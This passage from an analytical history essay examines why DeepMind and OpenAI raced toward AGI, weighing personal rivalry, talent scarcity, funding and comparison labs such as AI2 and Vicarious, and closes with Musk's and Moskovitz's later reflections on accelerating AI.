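again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. If the same teams knew each other's capabilities, it would average 67%. With enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero when the teams are ignorant and 42% when they are informed. A third ignorant team with enmity of 1 would lower everyone's safety level to a third. So the labs' ignorance may have protected them, although each new competitor reduced that protection.

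Even this version leaves out much of what happened. The model covers only racing by skimping on precautions, whereas DeepMind and OpenAI had few precautions to skip and competed by paying and spending more. It also gives every team the same enmity toward its rivals. Musk's hostility to DeepMind was intense, but researchers at the two labs were writing safety papers together, and there is little evidence of how DeepMind's leaders would have felt about a safe AGI built by OpenAI. In the model, the more capable team always wins when the gap in capability is public, but Google led by almost any measure in 2018 and was trying to catch up with OpenAI's chatbot by the end of 2022.

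### Ambition and distrust

Much of the rivalry came from personal relationships. The race "had always been personal for Musk," according to a history of the period on Big Think, which traces his feelings to his argument with Page in the summer of 2015. Altman had already proposed OpenAI by then, so the quarrel can only have deepened the rivalry. Big Think also blames the quarrel for the end of Musk and Page's friendship, while Fortune (2023) calls the battle to recruit Sutskever a big reason.

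Hassabis was no less driven. Hinton called him the most competitive person he had ever met, according to another *Book review* of Mallaby's history. Mallaby also describes Hassabis as angry with Musk and Hoffman, who both attended the meeting of DeepMind's ethics board before backing a competitor.

Musk sometimes wrote about AI as a contest between owners. In December 2018 he compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. He called Blue Origin "hopelessly behind SpaceX" and thought Bezos's ego kept him from seeing it. During the 2017 negotiations, Musk told Sutskever he would not be comfortable with less than 25% influence on a 16-member board. Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman how AGI connected to his "political goals."

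"Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman wrote in his private notes in September 2017, according to a court order quoted by Fortune (2026). Because the notes were private, the line is good evidence that he was thinking about getting rich. But it is weak evidence of why he joined OpenAI, because he wrote it almost two years after the launch, when the founders were negotiating over shares. That same month, he and Sutskever offered to give up their shares.

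Later events fit this explanation well. Musk said in July 2026 that the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk is not neutral about Altman, but he followed the same pattern himself. He did not trust Page or Hassabis with AGI and helped start OpenAI, then founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI. A shortage of money or researchers would have been a reason to merge these labs rather than keep founding new ones.

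Musk has also been more consistent about who controls AI than about whether a corporation does. The LessWrong *Book review* calls his old fear of a big corporation controlling AI strange to read now that he has merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate. If safety had been his only concern, he might have tried harder to improve DeepMind from within, but he agreed to help start a competitor before DeepMind's ethics board had met.

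Ambition is a weak explanation because it is so common. Silicon Valley was full of competitive people in 2015, and most of them did not start AI labs. OpenAI also offered its founders poor financial rewards at first. Musk got no shares for his donations, and Altman told him in 2022 that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had. They may have wanted power or a place in history, but AGI would seem a way to get either only to someone who believed it would be extraordinarily powerful. Brockman and Sutskever worried about a dictatorship under Hassabis, so they probably thought he could build something that powerful.

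### Scarce researchers

A simpler explanation is that DeepMind and OpenAI were competing to hire the same few people. The clearest cases of racing in these years concern pay. For example, OpenAI gave its founding team $100,000 raises because of a rumor about DeepMind. An employer competing for so few candidates would have had to pay more, whatever it believed about AGI.

Facebook is the best evidence for this view. It made some of the highest offers to the researchers on Brockman's 2016 list, although Zuckerberg considered fears about AI hysterical. It wanted people who could make neural networks work, and it could afford them. Other new labs also expected competition for staff. In September 2013, when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen was setting up a nonprofit AI institute in Seattle, Xconomy's *Paul Allen Hires Oren Etzioni for New Artificial Intelligence Push* (2013) predicted that the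 institute would compete for talent with Facebook and Google, which used the same machine-learning methods to target advertising.

The shortage of researchers explains how the labs competed better than why they did. OpenAI did not exist before December 2015, so its founders had no staff to protect. They chose to enter a market where they expected others to outbid them, and they made the shortage worse. Several of the people they hired took less money than they could have earned elsewhere, which is hard to explain if researchers and labs cared only about pay. OpenAI also offered them the chance to work on its mission, so the belief in AGI affected even the competition for staff.

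The rivalry also continued after salaries stopped being OpenAI's main expense. By 2018 the lab was spending most of its money on computing, and a shortage of researchers does not explain why it felt it had to keep up with Google in computing too.

### Money after all

The rivalry began before the boom in AI investment, but both labs depended on money from earlier technology booms. Google's advertising profits paid for DeepMind. Much of OpenAI's money came from Musk, who had made his first fortune from internet companies, and from Moskovitz, who had made his at Facebook.

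Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, technology journalist Brian Merchant sees OpenAI as a product of Silicon Valley in the decade of near-zero interest rates, when investors were looking for "unicorns," start-ups worth more than $1 billion. Windows Central reported that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, thinks whichever company can afford the necessary computing power will build AGI. The founders' beliefs and grudges may still have decided who tried to build it.

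The timing does not fit Merchant's argument well. The US Federal Reserve ended seven years of near-zero interest rates on December 16, 2015, five days after OpenAI announced its launch, and kept raising rates through 2018. The rivalry intensified as borrowing became more expensive. Low rates may have enlarged the donors' fortunes by pushing up share prices, but they do not explain why the donors spent part of them on AGI. Merchant's account fits OpenAI better after 2019, when it was looking for investors.

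Many people in Silicon Valley could also have paid for OpenAI's first full year, so a shortage of money did not keep others from starting similar labs. If money had been the main cause of the rivalry, there should have been far more of them.

A better argument is that money mattered because of the fear it caused. DeepMind's founders had considered AGI possible since 2010, but Musk tried to stop the company only when Google was about to own it. Google could give DeepMind more chips and researchers than any start-up could afford, which made its success seem more likely and Page's views more dangerous. On this view, OpenAI's founders felt they had to oppose DeepMind only once it had Google's money, which was corporate funding rather than investor capital. DeepMind might have managed without that money. The LessWrong reviewer thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that raising enough as an independent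 company was "possible, but hard." But both raised their billions several years later, when investors had seen much more of what AI could do.

### Labs that did not join the race

Two other labs of the same period had rich backers but, as far as anyone has reported, did not race to build AGI. Comparing them with DeepMind and OpenAI is a rough way to test the explanations.

Paul Allen's institute opened in 2014 as the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or AI2, with the computer scientist Oren Etzioni as chief executive. Like OpenAI, it was a nonprofit with a billionaire founder and, as Newsday describes it, a mission to advance AI for humanity's benefit. Etzioni promised researchers an "unencumbered focus" on hard questions, free of commercial pressure and the academic pressure to publish. OpenAI's founders also used the word "unencumbered" in a draft of their announcement two years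 later.

AI2 did not lack money or staff. Allen modeled it on his institute for brain science, which he had backed with $500 million, according to Xconomy. That is more than three times the donations OpenAI's nonprofit has received. GeekWire reported that AI2 had 75 employees in 2017 and that Etzioni called it the largest nonprofit AI research center in North America. If he was right, it was larger than OpenAI.

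Allen, however, came from a family of librarians and wanted to encode the knowledge in books so that a computer could answer people's questions more fully, according to *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in NY Times* (2014), a post by the University of Washington's computer science department. An earlier project of his had tried to build programs that could learn from science texts and pass high-school biology tests. Being first was not essential to this goal, so Allen had less reason to fear Google building such a program before AI2 than Musk had to fear Google building AGI. More than a decade later, AI2 is still releasing open models and is much less famous than OpenAI.

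The example of Vicarious suggests that aiming to build AGI is not enough to cause a race. The company began in California around 2010, at about the same time as DeepMind, and its published roadmap included AGI. Vicarious says it raised more than $250 million, nearly twice what donors gave OpenAI through 2021, from investors such as Bezos, Musk, Zuckerberg and Samsung. Moskovitz also invested.

Vicarious moved toward industrial robots. It was still secretive in March 2020, when it described its progress and an initial customer in *These Industrial Robots Get More Adept With Every Task*. Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, later bought the business. Most of the team that moved went to Intrinsic, while a smaller group, including chief technology officer Dileep George, joined DeepMind, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*.

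| Lab | Main source of money | Aim | Rival its leaders are known to have feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Investors, then Google | AGI | None documented |
| OpenAI, to 2018 | Donations | AGI | Google and DeepMind |
| Allen Institute for AI | Paul Allen | AI that uses the knowledge in books | None documented |
| Vicarious | Investors | AGI, later industrial robots | None documented |

Musk put money into DeepMind, Vicarious and OpenAI, but only OpenAI set out to beat a particular competitor. It did so without investor capital, while Vicarious, which had plenty, apparently did not race. The most obvious difference is that OpenAI's founders both believed AGI would bring great power and distrusted the people most likely to build it.

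Two labs are a small sample, and both comparisons have flaws. AI2 did not say it was trying to build AGI first, so its case can't be used to separate the effect of that belief from the effect of having an enemy. Vicarious did aim at AGI, but its leaders may have wanted to race and fallen behind. They may also have complained about DeepMind in private. OpenAI's fears are public largely because Musk sued, and no court has released a similar set of emails from Vicarious. DeepMind's entry in the table could be blank for the same reason.

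### Did OpenAI speed Google up?

Musk now thinks he sped up the race. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that OpenAI and then Anthropic had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention," according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

People seldom volunteer that their own projects backfired, which makes Musk's statement more believable. But it also gives him a large part in the history of AI and a partial excuse for what he did next. He added that all roads seem to lead to faster AI, so one could either be sad about it or "join the club," as he had done with xAI. Musk knows what he intended in 2015, but he is much less able to know what Google would have done without OpenAI.

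DeepMind's budget and its work on AlphaGo show little sign that OpenAI made Google move faster before 2018. OpenAI may even have slowed Google's research slightly at first by hiring Sutskever away from Google, where he would have had far more computing power.

The labs' influence on each other is easier to see in their work on language. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that handles long passages of text well. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model, released in June 2018. Four months later Google released BERT, and its researchers made one version the same size as OpenAI's model to compare the two. BERT later became one of Microsoft's reasons for investing in OpenAI. Google's researchers were clearly paying attention to OpenAI, but wanting to beat another group's result is normal in science and does not mean that Google's managers spent more or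 took fewer precautions.

OpenAI's effect on Google is hard to dispute after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Google and Facebook "hastily launched product development cycles of their own," Merchant writes, and Google soon merged its two AI labs. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had announced in May 2021 but not released widely, so OpenAI probably hastened Google's products more than the underlying research. No one knows how much later Google would have released a chatbot on its own.

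In OpenAI's early days, some people there argued for going faster because they worried about a "hardware overhang," in which slow research leaves the world with a large stock of powerful chips before anyone knows how to build advanced AI. Once somebody found the method, they could run it on all those chips at once, and AI would improve too suddenly for people to adapt. Starting earlier, with fewer chips, might make the change more gradual. The argument works only if faster research does not also speed up chip production. ChatGPT's success did speed it up, by drawing enormous sums into data centers.

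Moskovitz was investing in AI by 2012, when people he knew through his philanthropy were already worried about its dangers. He dismissed their concerns as science fiction, assuming that developers would keep a powerful system disconnected from other computers and turn it off if something went wrong. In 2025 he told Stratechery that this assumption was "so dumb," because connecting a new model to the internet turned out to be the first thing developers do.

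He described a "super real tension" in paying for AI safety work at labs that also make AI more powerful, and said he did not feel he had resolved it. Even research into how neural networks work can help a lab build stronger ones. He also defended the researchers who had worried about GPT-2 in 2019. He thought they had feared that releasing it would speed up the race, not that the model itself would take over the world. He called the release "the starting gun," the image Metz had used for the Hinton auction of 2012.

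Moskovitz did not call the $30 million grant to OpenAI a mistake. The money probably helped the lab move faster, but it also bought a say in the lab's safety work, and nobody has shown which effect was larger. By his account, his view of what drives AI development changed most. He said he had come to appreciate "Moloch and the underlying capitalist forces." People concerned with AI safety use the name Moloch for competition that pushes everyone into choices none of them would have made alone. Moskovitz said this while he was a board observer at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.
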